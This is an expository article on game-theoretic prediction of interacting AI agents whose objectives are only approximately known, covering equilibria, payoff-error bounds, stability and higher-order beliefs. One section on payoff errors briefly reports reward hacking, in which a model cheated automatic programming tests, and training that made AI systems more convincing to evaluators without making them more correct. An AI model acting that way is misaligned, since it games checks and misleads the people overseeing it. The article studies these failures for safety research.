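# Predicting the behaviour of interacting AI agents whose objectives are only approximately known

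## Games, objectives and where the errors come from

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. An analyst writes down who the agents are, what each can do and how much each values every possible result, then derives what they will do together. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its first general form in 1944, and economists have since applied it to markets, auctions and arms control. The agents may also be AI systems, such as trading programs, self-driving cars or assistants that negotiate for their users. In models of these systems, the objectives are usually the least reliable part. Developers train an agent on a numerical reward that only approximates what they want, and the trained agent may end up pursuing something different from both. The quality of the prediction then depends on how sensitive it is to errors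 in the objectives.

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% in a very short time and high-frequency trading programs played a major role. They expect encounters between AI systems to become more common, and the stakes to rise, as these systems control more of the world. They also argue that AI agents differ from the people for whom economists developed game theory, because software can meet a near-copy of itself and one program can sometimes read another's source code.

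The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has put this problem on its research agenda. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* describes the best current guesses about powerful systems as a mixture of extrapolation from today's models, the equilibria of idealised agents, and optimal play by agents with limited computing power. AISI wants to know how well safety proposals hold up when the equilibrium concept or modelling assumptions change, which concepts suit AI agents, and what happens when an agent has actions that nobody foresaw. It adds that developers can change an AI's objective in response to its behaviour by training it further, a complication that most of economics does not have.

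### The Share and Guard game

In game theory, a game consists of agents, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each agent in every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent by that agent's own objective, and it need not represent a feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry, a standard reading since the 1950s is that an agent's payoffs describe whatever its behaviour suggests it consistently acts to make more probable, so the theory covers bees and firms as well as people. It covers software for the same reason. The entry also stresses that payoffs must rest on sound empirical evidence, because they are part of what defines the game.

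Suppose two AI agents, run by different firms, each hold data that the other could use. Without seeing the other's choice, each agent chooses either Share, which opens its data to the other, or Guard, which means keeping its data and working alone. If both share, each gets a payoff of 4. An agent that shares while the other guards gets 0. An agent that guards gets x, whatever the other does. The table gives the payoff of the agent that chooses the row, and the payoffs are symmetric.

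| | The other shares | The other guards |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 4 | 0 |
| **Guard** | x | x |

A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the other agent is certain to share, Share yields 4 and Guard yields x, so Share is the best response when x is below 4. If the other agent is certain to guard, Share yields 0, so Guard is best when x is above 0. Usually the agent is uncertain and expects the other to share with some probability p. Share then yields 4p on average and Guard yields x, so Share is best when p is at least x/4. That threshold is one in four when x = 1 and three in four when x = 3.

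To predict behaviour from a game, the analyst also needs a solution concept, a rule that takes a game and returns the behaviour regarded as possible in it. Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Game-to-Real Gap*, treat the game and solution concept together as the predictive model, because the game alone only records options and preferences. The best-known solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each agent such that none gains by changing its own alone. An equilibrium is strict if any agent that changed its strategy alone would do worse. For any x between 0 and 4, the Share and Guard game has two strict equilibria, one where both agents share and one where both guard. An agent that switched alone would reduce its payoff from 4 to x in the first and from x to 0 in the second. If one agent shares while the other guards, either would gain by switching, so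 this is not an equilibrium.

Agents may also randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, such as sharing on one run in four. The game has a third Nash equilibrium, in which each agent shares with probability exactly x/4. This leaves the other agent indifferent between its two actions, so the equilibrium is not strict. Oddly, the agents share more often in this equilibrium when the payoff from Guard is higher, because it then takes more sharing to keep the other agent indifferent.

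Even an analyst who knows every payoff exactly is therefore left with three Nash equilibria. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that someone who only wants to predict generally wants the full list. A developer also has to get the agents to the same good equilibrium, because agents that aim for different ones can reach a bad outcome that is not an equilibrium. Which strict equilibrium is safer for an agent unsure of its partner depends on whether x is above or below 2, a comparison economists call risk dominance.

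A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions that the agents would follow if a mediator privately told each its part, so their choices can depend on a common signal. Suppose the mediator tosses a coin and tells both agents to share on heads and both to guard on tails. An agent told to share can infer that the other was told the same, so obeying yields 4, while disobeying yields x. The instruction to guard is just as safe to obey. A clock that both agents can read could replace the mediator. With such a signal, the agents share half the time and always choose the same action, which they could not do by randomising independently.

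The games so far assume that each agent knows what the other wants. In 1967 and 1968 the economist John Harsanyi extended the theory to agents that don't, using what are now called Bayesian games. Each agent has a type, which describes its payoffs and its beliefs about the other agents, and chance draws the types from a distribution that all the agents know. Suppose nine agents in ten have x = 1 and the rest have x = 5. An agent with x = 5 guards whatever it expects the other to do, since 5 beats 4. If all the agents with x = 1 share, each of them meets a sharing partner nine times in ten, and sharing is worthwhile for them above one in four. Sharing at x = 1 and guarding at x = 5 is therefore an equilibrium, as is guarding by every agent. A Bayesian game accounts for the agents' uncertainty about each other, but someone still has to supply the distribution of types. Ferguson and colleagues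 say of game models in general that a solution is only as useful as its inputs are accurate.

Some errors in the payoffs do no harm. Adding a constant to an agent's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes no prediction of behaviour. With x = 3, multiplying by 10 and adding 7 turns the payoffs 4, 0 and 3 into 47, 7 and 37, and Share is still best when the other agent shares with a probability of at least 0.75. Adding an amount that depends only on what the other agent does is also harmless, since the agent cannot affect it. Tewolde (2021) proved in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* that no other transformations that change each payoff separately preserve the Nash equilibria of every game. Knowing only how an agent ranks outcomes is therefore not enough to predict its choices when it is unsure what the other agent will do. For example,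 squaring the payoffs 4, 0 and 3 preserves their order and both strict equilibria, but lowers the threshold for sharing from 0.75 to about 0.56. An agent that expects sharing with probability 0.6 would guard under the true payoffs and share under the squared ones.

### Four sources of payoff error

A payoff error is the difference between an agent's actual payoff and its payoff in the model. For AI agents, these errors have four main sources, which affect predictions differently.

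The reward function may differ from what the designer wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misspecification and cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. In reward hacking, a severe form of the problem, a model exploits a flaw in the reward function. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned during training to cheat the automatic tests on programming tasks.

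If an agent pursues its reward, flaws included, an analyst who models it with that reward will predict its behaviour correctly but can misjudge how good the outcome is. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates behaviour from its evaluation by defining two games over the same actions. The agent game uses the machines' payoffs, which determine behaviour, and the principal game uses the payoffs of the people they act for, which determine how good the result is. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn, worth 6 to a car, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both take the same road, each loses 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront road. The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. A passenger who wanted the scenic road gets a poor trip, even though the analyst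 predicted the cars' routes correctly. The prediction fails only if the analyst has mistaken the passengers' wishes for the cars' payoffs.

Training can also instil a goal other than the reward, and this does change behaviour. In the standard experiment, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent skilfully made its way to the old spot. There was nothing wrong with the reward: as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses, the agent earned it if and only if it took the coin. (The same paper notes that a bad reward and a badly learned goal can occur together.)

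*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained beside an expert that did so. The agent learned to follow its partner, a goal that matched the reward only as long as the partner visited the spheres in the right order. In both experiments the agent kept its skills. This matters for prediction because a competent agent with the wrong goal is still a player in a game, but not the game the analyst wrote down. Something similar could happen with Share and Guard. An agent that trains only with partners that share might learn the goal of scoring points or the goal of sharing, and its training record would look the same either way. With a partner that guards, an agent with the first goal would learn to switch, while an agent with the second would keep sharing and scoring 0.

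An analyst may also estimate the objective wrongly, for instance from too little data. If the analyst is an outside observer, this error affects only the forecast, not the agents' behaviour. If the analyst writes x = 3 and the truth is x = 5, joint Share stays on the list of predictions although the agents would never play it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) bounds the error for rewards learned from people's stated preferences. Apart from a harmless shift and rescaling, the error shrinks with high probability in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves the bound, and an equilibrium of the learned game is at least an approximate equilibrium (an epsilon-equilibrium) of the true game. In that setting the learned reward also determines the agents' policies, so the error affects their behaviour too.

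Finally, the agents may misjudge one another. In the set-up of Ferguson and colleagues, each agent knows its own costs, guesses the others', solves the resulting game and plays its own part of that solution. The agents may therefore play parts of different solutions. Suppose both agents have x = 1. Agent A knows this and plays Share, expecting B to do the same. Agent B wrongly believes that A has x = 5, so it expects A to guard and guards too. A, which had every payoff right, gets 0 instead of the 4 it expected, while B gets the 1 it expected. An outside analyst who knew both agents' payoffs perfectly would also have missed this result, because it is not an equilibrium of the true game. The problem can also extend beyond a single round. In a simulated market with two firms, *Stability Despite Misalignment* (2026) shows that differences between the agents' imagined games can remove a stable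 equilibrium that exists when both use the same model.

### What has to stay stable

Whether a prediction survives such errors depends on what it predicts. An analyst may want to predict the agents' actions, the frequencies of those actions over many runs, each agent's payoff, or total welfare, meaning the sum or average of the payoffs. An error can affect some of these and not others. If x rises from 1 to 2, the two strict equilibria consist of the same actions as before, but the frequency of sharing in the mixed equilibrium rises from one in four to one in two, and the payoff from joint Guard doubles. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, payoffs can be steadier than actions, because there may be several equilibria but each player's payoff is the same in all of them.

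Payoff predictions can also be the first to fail. Ferguson and colleagues study agents on a network whose costs depend on their neighbours' actions. Although the equilibrium in these games is unique and moves continuously with the parameters, for any disagreement between the agents' models, however small, they construct a case in which every agent's cost exceeds its own forecast by an arbitrarily large amount. These large errors arise in networks that barely damp disturbances, such as a ring in which each link passes on nearly all of what it receives.

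Conclusions about welfare are even less robust, because a change in payoffs that doesn't affect behaviour can reverse which outcome is better. When x = 3, each agent gets 4 from joint Share and 3 from joint Guard. If each agent also gets a bonus of 5 whenever the other guards, best responses and equilibria don't change, because no agent controls its own bonus. But joint Guard now gives each agent 8, which makes it the better outcome for both. Observing the agents' choices in this game would never reveal the difference.

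Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which a modest error in agents' objectives changes their behaviour enough to ruin welfare. Two agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their half of a service, and the service is only as good as the worse half. People care only about that quality. The agents also care about it, but each gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 loses one point of quality but gains two of bonus, for a total of 10. The same incentive to undercut exists at every level above 0, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Adding quality levels can make the bonus an arbitrarily small part of the stakes without changing this result. An analyst who knows about the bonus predicts the collapse exactly, but one who models the payoff as quality alone finds an equilibrium at every matching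 level, the best of which is 7.

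## Small payoff errors and the equilibria they move

Suppose the agents know the true game and play one of its Nash equilibria, but each payoff in the analyst's model may be off by up to a small amount, delta. Balcan and Braverman (2010), in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games*, treat this as the usual situation. For example, the profits of two firms may depend on the price of oil, which an analyst can estimate but not know in advance. Balcan and Braverman argue that if slightly different payoffs lead to very different equilibria, a prediction from the model is meaningless.

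### The 2-delta bound

An epsilon-equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no agent can gain more than epsilon by changing its own. Every Nash equilibrium of the model is an epsilon-equilibrium of the true game, with epsilon equal to twice delta. To see why, suppose that one agent in an equilibrium of the model switches to another action while the others keep their strategies.

1. The true payoff from switching exceeds the model's figure for switching by at most delta.
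2. The model's figure for switching is no higher than its figure for staying, because the strategies are in equilibrium in the model.
3. The model's figure for staying exceeds the true payoff from staying by at most delta.

The agent therefore gains at most 2 delta by switching. The same bound holds when agents randomise, because an average of payoffs that are each off by at most delta is also off by at most delta.

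The same proof works with the two games exchanged, so any equilibrium the agents play in the true game is a 2-delta-equilibrium of the model. An analyst who knows delta, but not which payoffs are wrong or in which direction, can therefore list all the model's 2-delta-equilibria and be sure that the list includes the equilibrium the agents play.

That list is longer than it needs to be. Suppose one action pays an agent 1 and another pays 0.9, whatever anyone else does. Choosing between them by coin toss lowers the agent's average payoff by 0.05 compared with always taking the better action, so this is part of a 0.05-equilibrium. But payoff errors of up to 0.025 could not explain the coin toss, because the better action would still pay at least 0.05 more, and an agent in equilibrium would never play the worse one. Balcan and Braverman therefore use a stricter definition, the well-supported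 epsilon-equilibrium, in which every action that an agent plays with positive probability must pay within epsilon of the best action.

Balcan and Braverman prove that, in games with two agents, a pair of strategies is a well-supported 2-delta-equilibrium of the original game if and only if it is an exact equilibrium of some game whose payoffs differ from the original's by at most delta. To construct that game, they shift the payoffs of the actions in use by at most delta until these actions tie for best, and lower the payoffs of the others where necessary. An analyst who knows only that the payoff errors are at most delta therefore cannot rule out any well-supported 2-delta-equilibrium.

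A strict equilibrium remains an equilibrium if every agent would lose more than 2 delta by switching alone, because errors of the permitted size cannot turn that loss into a gain. In the Share and Guard game, an agent loses 4 − x by leaving joint Share and x by leaving joint Guard, so these remain equilibria when payoff errors are smaller than (4 − x)/2 and x/2, respectively.

| | Joint Share survives errors below | Joint Guard survives errors below |
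|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| x = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If x = 3 and each payoff may be off by 0.5, joint Share and Guard could both have a true payoff of 3.5, which is a tie. An analyst who is sure of the 4 and the 0 and doubts only x can tolerate errors twice as large, because only one of the two payoffs being compared can be wrong. The analyst can make this check from the model alone, but it shows only that an equilibrium remains possible, not that the agents will play it rather than another one.

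### Equilibria that vanish

Suppose an analyst builds a series of models whose payoff errors shrink to zero and picks one equilibrium from each. If these equilibria converge, their limit is an equilibrium of the true game. This is because an agent in the true game can gain at most twice a model's payoff error by deviating from that model's equilibrium, and this bound shrinks to zero along with the error.

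The reverse does not hold, because a true equilibrium may have no counterpart in the model, however small the error. Suppose x is exactly 4. Joint Share is then a Nash equilibrium, though not a strict one, since an agent that switched to Guard would still get 4. An analyst who estimates x as 4.001 finds that Guard is best whatever the other agent does, so joint Share is not an equilibrium of the model. A more precise estimate gives the same result as long as it is above 4. Rounding can cause the opposite error. If x is really 4.001 and the analyst rounds it to 4, joint Share is an equilibrium of the model, although the agents would never play it.

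Joint Share disappears by merging with the mixed equilibrium, whose probability of sharing is x/4. This probability is 0.975 when x = 3.9 and reaches 1 when x = 4. Above 4, neither equilibrium exists.

Joint Guard, at least, remains an equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has an equilibrium, so a small error can't remove all of them. That guarantee does not extend to every game in which agents choose from a continuous range. If two agents each pick a number and each wants to match the other exactly, every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium. If one of them instead wants to be higher than the other by 0.001, there is no equilibrium. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2014) gives a similar example, in which an arbitrarily small change in costs removes a continuum of equilibria. It also gives a condition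 that rules this out for local equilibria, where no agent gains by slightly changing its own choice. Each agent's cost must curve upwards around its choice, and the optimality conditions for all the agents must together have only one solution nearby. A small, smooth change in the costs then moves the equilibrium instead of removing it. The matching game doesn't qualify because a whole line of points satisfies the optimality conditions.

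### Near-equilibria far from any equilibrium

The 2-delta bound limits how much an agent could gain by deviating, but not how far the agents' behaviour may be from the prediction. In the example of two agents that undercut each other on quality, both choosing 7 is a 1-equilibrium because undercutting gains only one point, but in the sole exact equilibrium both choose 0.

A prisoner's dilemma makes the gap clearer. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this example, the gain from defecting is only 0.01. The table gives the payoff of the agent that chooses the row.

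| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | 0.99 |
| **Defect** | 4.01 | 1 |

Joint cooperation is a 0.01-equilibrium and pays each agent 4. The only Nash equilibrium is joint defection, which pays 1. With payoff errors of just 0.006, the analyst could write 4.006 for joint cooperation and 4.004 for defecting against a cooperator, and so predict joint cooperation as a strict equilibrium. The 2-delta bound still holds, but the predicted actions are wrong and the predicted payoff is about four times the equilibrium payoff. The difference between approximate and exact equilibria also matters for computation. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) warns that an algorithm that has found an epsilon-equilibrium may be no closer to an exact one.

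Whether an agent would bother to collect the last 0.01 is a separate question, and it matters a good deal when agents meet repeatedly. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma with larger stakes for exactly 100 rounds. In each round, each agent gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and its partner 0. As *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes, every Nash equilibrium and every correlated equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known, finite number of times leads to defection in every round. If a Nash equilibrium included any cooperation, there would be a last round in which some agent cooperates. That agent could gain by defecting in that round instead, and the other could not punish it, because both defect in all later rounds anyway.

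Radner (1980), in *Collusive Behavior in Noncooperative Epsilon-Equilibria of Oligopolies with Long but Finite Lives*, studied firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and accept any strategy that earns nearly as much as their best response. In the resulting epsilon-equilibria, a cartel can last for any given duration if the industry lives long enough relative to the number of firms, but when there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every epsilon-equilibrium stays close to the competitive outcome.

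The 100-round game shows why a long horizon helps. If each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good, an agent that defects early gains 2 once but loses 3 in every later round. Its best deviation is therefore to defect only in round 100. That gains 2 points in total, or 0.02 per round, so the cooperative strategies form a 0.02-equilibrium in average payoffs. With 1,000 rounds, the figure would be 0.002. Conlon (1996), in *Cooperation for pennies*, found a stronger effect in games whose payoffs vary smoothly with the actions. In these games, very small values of epsilon support full cooperation until very near the end, and behaviour depends little on the exact value.

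Averaging over the whole game hides how much an agent could gain by defecting in the last round. An agent that cooperates in round 100 gives up 2 of a possible 6 points, which averages to only 0.02 per round. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) therefore measures an agent's shortfall when it could deviate rather than from the start of the game. By that measure, an agent will cooperate to the end of this game only if it is willing to forgo 2 points.

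The choice of measure matters in the same way for payoff errors. An agent that lost 2 points for being the first to defect would have no reason to defect in round 100, yet leaving this penalty out of the model changes the agent's average payoff by at most 0.02. An analyst whose model is accurate to within 0.02 on average may therefore fail to predict 100 rounds of cooperation. But if the errors affect only the payoffs within each round and stay below 0.5, defecting remains the better action in every round, so the prediction of constant defection still holds. Analysts who report that a model of a repeated game is accurate to within delta therefore need to state whether delta applies to each round or to the average.

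### Errors in mixed predictions

Small payoff errors affect mixed equilibria in an odd way. In matching pennies, two agents each choose heads or tails. The row agent wins if the choices match, and the column agent wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. In the only equilibrium, each agent chooses heads half the time.

Suppose the row agent's payoff for matching on heads rises from 1 to 2 and all other payoffs stay the same. If the column agent plays heads with probability q, the row agent's expected payoff is 2q − (1 − q) from heads and (1 − q) − q from tails. These are equal when q = 0.4, so the column agent's equilibrium probability of heads falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The row agent's stays at 0.5, because that probability makes the column agent indifferent and the column agent's payoffs have not changed.

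Now that heads pays the row agent more, the column agent plays heads less often in equilibrium, while the row agent plays it no more often than before. An error in one agent's payoffs therefore makes the forecast of the other agent's behaviour wrong. The row agent's average payoff rises from 0 to 0.2.

In the Share and Guard game, errors of up to delta in every payoff can shift the mixed equilibrium's probability of sharing to any value between (x − 2 delta)/4 and (x + 2 delta)/4. With x = 3 and delta = 0.2, the range is 0.65 to 0.85. The same errors do not change either strict equilibrium.

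Balcan and Braverman analyse a closely related game. Each agent can stay at home, which pays 1/2 whatever the other does, or go to one of several meeting places, which pays 1 if the other is there and 0 if not. With a single meeting place, this is the Share and Guard game with x = 2 and every payoff divided by 4. The game has many equilibria, but their results imply that payoff errors below 1/12 can produce only equilibria close to an original one, with probabilities that differ by at most four times the error. They also show that in games that are stable in this sense, an algorithm given a slightly wrong copy of the payoffs can still find strategies close to a true equilibrium. Their condition does not require a unique equilibrium, so an analyst may know every equilibrium accurately without knowing which one the agents will choose.

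Harsanyi's purification theorem of 1973 shows how a mixed equilibrium can describe agents' behaviour even if the agents do not randomise. It answers a common objection to mixed predictions, which is that an agent indifferent between heads and tails loses nothing by playing heads 90% of the time and so has no reason to choose exactly 50%. Suppose each agent's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, in a way that only that agent observes. Each agent then has a definite best action on almost every occasion. An opponent or analyst who cannot see the variations observes only how often each action is played, and as the variations shrink, these frequencies approach those of the mixed equilibrium.

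Suppose each agent in the modified matching pennies game receives a private bonus for choosing heads, and the bonus is equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. In equilibrium, the column agent chooses heads whenever its bonus exceeds about 0.02, or 40.0% of the time, and the row agent chooses heads whenever its bonus exceeds about −0.001, or 50.5% of the time. Neither agent randomises, but these frequencies are almost exactly the 40% and 50% of the mixed equilibrium. If the bonuses range from −1 to 1, the frequencies are about 42% and 54%, so the mixed equilibrium is still a fair approximation.

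Harsanyi's argument requires the private variations to be independent between agents, and it works for almost all payoffs. It fails, for example, when a mixed equilibrium uses an action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, because even a small chance of the bad case makes the agent avoid that action. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a mixed equilibrium rather than another kind. If x varies slightly and privately in the Share and Guard game, the agents can still share every time or guard every time. The theorem justifies reading a mixed equilibrium as a forecast of frequencies, but those frequencies remain as sensitive to the analyst's errors as before.

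### Why zero-sum payoffs are steadier

In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-agent game of this kind has a value, which is an average payoff that the first agent can guarantee itself and the second can prevent it from exceeding.

If the model and the true game are both zero-sum and no payoff in the model is off by more than delta, the model's value v is also off by at most delta. A strategy that guarantees the first agent v in the model guarantees it at least v − delta in the true game. Likewise, the second agent can hold the first to at most v + delta.

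Matching pennies becomes zero-sum again if the column agent loses 2 when both agents choose heads. Both then play heads with probability 0.4, and the value rises from 0 to 0.2, although the altered payoff rose by 1. Payoff errors in a zero-sum game never move the value by more than the largest error, but even small errors can change which actions the agents choose. Suppose one action gives the first agent 1 and another gives 1.001, whatever the opponent does. Errors of 0.001 can then reverse the predicted choice completely, while moving the value by at most 0.001.

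The result still holds approximately if the true game is only approximately zero-sum. Suppose the model is zero-sum with value v, and each agent's true payoffs differ from the model's by at most delta. In any equilibrium of the true game, the first agent gets at least v − delta and the second at least −v − delta, because each can guarantee that much whatever the other does. Their true payoffs add up to at most 2 delta, so the first agent's payoff lies between v − delta and v + 3 delta in every equilibrium. No comparable bound exists for games like Share and Guard, in which the agents have a common interest in reaching one equilibrium rather than another. With x = 1, for example, joint Share gives each agent 4 and joint Guard gives each only 1.

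### Essential equilibria and strategic stability

Joint Share at x = 4 illustrates the kind of equilibrium that a careful analyst would want to exclude. In 1962 the mathematicians Wu Wen-tsün and Jiang Jia-he introduced a definition that excludes such equilibria. An equilibrium is essential if, for any margin, however narrow, every game with sufficiently similar payoffs has an equilibrium within that margin of the original. Strict equilibria are essential because small payoff errors don't move them at all.

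Many mixed equilibria meet it too. *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026) calls this property "payoff-robust" and studies symmetric equilibria in which every action has positive probability. It associates each such equilibrium with a model of a population whose composition changes over time. If the model's matrix of derivatives at the equilibrium is invertible, the equilibrium is payoff-robust, even against errors that make the game asymmetric. This condition does not require the population to return to the equilibrium after a disturbance, so behaviour may drift away from an equilibrium that payoff errors cannot remove.

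In a mean field game, which models a very large population, each agent has a negligible effect on the others and responds only to their distribution. *Essential Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games* (2020) shows that a uniquely optimal deterministic strategy stays optimal after a small change to the game. For the equilibrium to be essential, though, the strategy must also produce a population distribution in the changed game that is close to the original one.

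Wu and Jiang proved that an arbitrarily small change of payoffs can turn any finite game into one in which every equilibrium is essential. Ties still matter when agents move in sequence, because the structure of the game creates them. An agent's plan for a situation that never arises has no effect on its payoff, so plans that differ only there are tied.

Suppose agent B sees A's choice before making its own. If A guards, the exchange ends and each gets 3. If A shares, B can share, which gives each of them 4, or guard, which gives B 3 and A nothing. In one equilibrium both share. In another, A guards because B plans to guard, and this plan doesn't reduce B's payoff because B never has to carry it out. Guarding is optimal for A whenever B plans to guard with a probability of at least one in four, so there is a range of equilibria in which A guards. These guarding equilibria disappear if there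 is any chance that A shares by mistake, because B would then strictly prefer to plan to share.

Kohlberg and Mertens asked which equilibria are self-enforcing in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986), and proposed three conditions that such a prediction should meet. Backward induction requires agents' plans to make sense at every later point in the game, and B's plan to guard fails this condition. Iterated dominance requires the prediction to survive the repeated removal of inferior actions. Invariance requires equivalent descriptions of a game to lead to the same prediction. No rule that always selects a single equilibrium can meet all their requirements, so they defined stability for sets of equilibria.

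Kohlberg and Mertens call a set of equilibria stable if, whenever each agent has a small chance of playing each of its actions by mistake, the resulting game has an equilibrium close to some member of the set. The set must also contain no equilibria that aren't needed to meet this condition. Such mistakes are equivalent to a particular kind of small payoff error, since they slightly change the payoff an agent can expect from each action it intends to take. Kohlberg and Mertens also defined hyperstable sets, which must still have an equilibrium nearby after any small payoff error, both in the game itself and in every equivalent description of it. Every finite game has at least one connected, hyperstable set of equilibria.

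Sets can leave part of the behaviour undetermined. If A instead gets 4.5 from guarding in the game above, it guards whatever B plans. If the analyst's table then lists slightly different payoffs for B's two plans when A guards, the model will select one plan or the other, depending on the error. The analyst can't safely predict B's plan, but can safely predict A's choice and the outcome.

Wilson's *Characterizations of Stable Equilibria of Games* reports a result, obtained with Srihari Govindan, that a connected component of equilibria is hyperstable if and only if its topological index is not zero. The index is the sum of the signs, +1 or −1, of the equilibria into which the component splits after a typical small change in payoffs. The indices of all the components in a game add up to 1. When x is between 0 and 4, joint Share and joint Guard each have index 1 and the mixed equilibrium has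 index −1. At x = 4 the mixed equilibrium merges with joint Share, and their indices add up to zero, so the merged equilibrium can vanish.

For every x strictly between 0 and 4, however, all three equilibria of the Share and Guard game are essential, and each forms a stable set on its own. Stability excludes fragile predictions but does not choose between robust ones. Kajii and Morris (2020) explain in *Refinements and higher-order beliefs* that, for a single equilibrium, stability means surviving every pattern of small, independent mistakes, as every strict equilibrium does. They also show that a strict equilibrium can fail once the agents themselves have small, correlated doubts about one another's payoffs.

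## When agents are unsure of one another's payoffs

The results on small payoff errors apply when the agents know the true game and only the analyst's model is wrong. In a Bayesian game, the agents themselves are unsure of one another's payoffs. For example, a firm might think there is a 1% chance that another firm has given its agent unusual instructions. Adding such a small doubt to the model can overturn the prediction, even if the predicted equilibrium is strict. An agent with ordinary payoffs has to consider whether the other agent's payoffs are unusual, whether the other agent suspects the same of it, and so on. Through these beliefs about others' beliefs, called higher-order beliefs, a doubt about one rare case can affect behaviour in every case.

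### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) examined two agents who want to coordinate, but only one learns which game they are playing. Their computers exchange automatic confirmations, any of which may fail to arrive.

His argument also applies to the Share and Guard game. Suppose agent B always has x = 3, and agent A has x = 3 in 99% of cases. In the other 1%, A has x = 5 and guards regardless of what it expects B to do. Only A observes its own x. If it is 3, A's computer notifies B's computer, B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is. Each agent sees only the messages that reach it.

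An agent with x = 3 shares only if it believes the other agent is at least 75% likely to share.

1. If A has x = 5, it guards.
2. If B receives no message, either A has x = 5 (a 1% chance) or A has x = 3 and its first message got lost (a 0.99% chance). The first explanation is slightly more likely, so B expects A to share with a probability of at most 0.4975. B guards.
3. If A has x = 3 but receives no confirmation, either its message got lost or B's confirmation did. The first is again slightly more likely, because the confirmation could only get lost if the message arrived. If A's message got lost, B guards by step 2. A therefore guards.
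4. If B receives one message and nothing more, either its confirmation got lost or A's next message did. In the first case A guards by step 3, so B guards too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so both agents always guard. When x is 3 for both, an average of 99 messages arrive before one gets lost. By then each agent knows that x is 3, knows that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of levels. Both would get 4 instead of 3 if they shared, but they don't share in any equilibrium of this game. More reliable mail doesn't help, because when an agent gets no reply, it is always slightly more likely that its own message got lost than that the reply did.

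A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Rubinstein's example shows that agents can behave very differently when this chain is long but finite. In the version worked through in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the state that starts the chain has a probability of 51%, but the example above needs only 1%. The unusual case can also come later in the chain. In a version from their later survey, Kajii and Morris give one agent an overriding reason to play safe only when it has received exactly k messages. This case becomes rarer as k grows, yet the ordinary agents always play safe, whether they have received more or fewer than k messages.

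The result depends on x. With x = 1, an agent needs only a 0.25 probability that the other will share to make sharing worthwhile, so B can share even if it hears nothing, as long as A shares whenever its payoffs are ordinary. A different doubt then rules out both agents guarding. Suppose there is a 1% chance that A has x = −1 and shares whatever happens. If B receives no message, it expects A to share with probability at least 0.5025, so Share is worth at least 2.01 to B, compared with 1 for Guard. Sharing now spreads along the chain as guarding did before.

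Whether the agents coordinate also depends on how they communicate. *Faulty Communication* finds that the failure to coordinate persists with more realistic timing of messages, and with more than two agents who meet publicly but never all at once. However, *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that agents can coordinate if a mediator informs them symmetrically. In the Share and Guard game, suppose a mediator learns that x is 3 and notifies each agent separately, and each notice has a 1% chance of getting lost. An agent that receives its notice is 99% sure that the other received one too, so both can share when notified. The agents have fewer levels of knowledge than after a long exchange of confirmations, but more confidence in each other's behaviour.

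### Equilibria that survive every small doubt

An analyst rarely knows what form the agents' doubts take, so Kajii and Morris, in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (1995; final version 1997), asked which equilibria survive every form of doubt. They start with a game whose payoffs everyone knows and consider Bayesian games with the same agents and actions. With probability 1 − epsilon, every agent's payoffs match the original game and every agent knows that its own payoffs do. Otherwise, the payoffs can be anything. The agents may have any private information, but they must share a common prior, which means they agree on the probabilities before receiving that information.

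An equilibrium is robust to incomplete information if, for small enough epsilon, every such Bayesian game has an equilibrium with nearly the same frequencies of joint actions. The payoff errors considered earlier could affect every case but never exceeded delta, whereas here the payoffs are exactly right in almost every case and the errors in the rest can be huge. The definition requires only one equilibrium of the Bayesian game to be close to the prediction. With x = 1 and no doubt about payoffs, for example, both agents guarding is still an equilibrium. Calling joint Share robust therefore means only that sufficiently small doubts can't rule it out.

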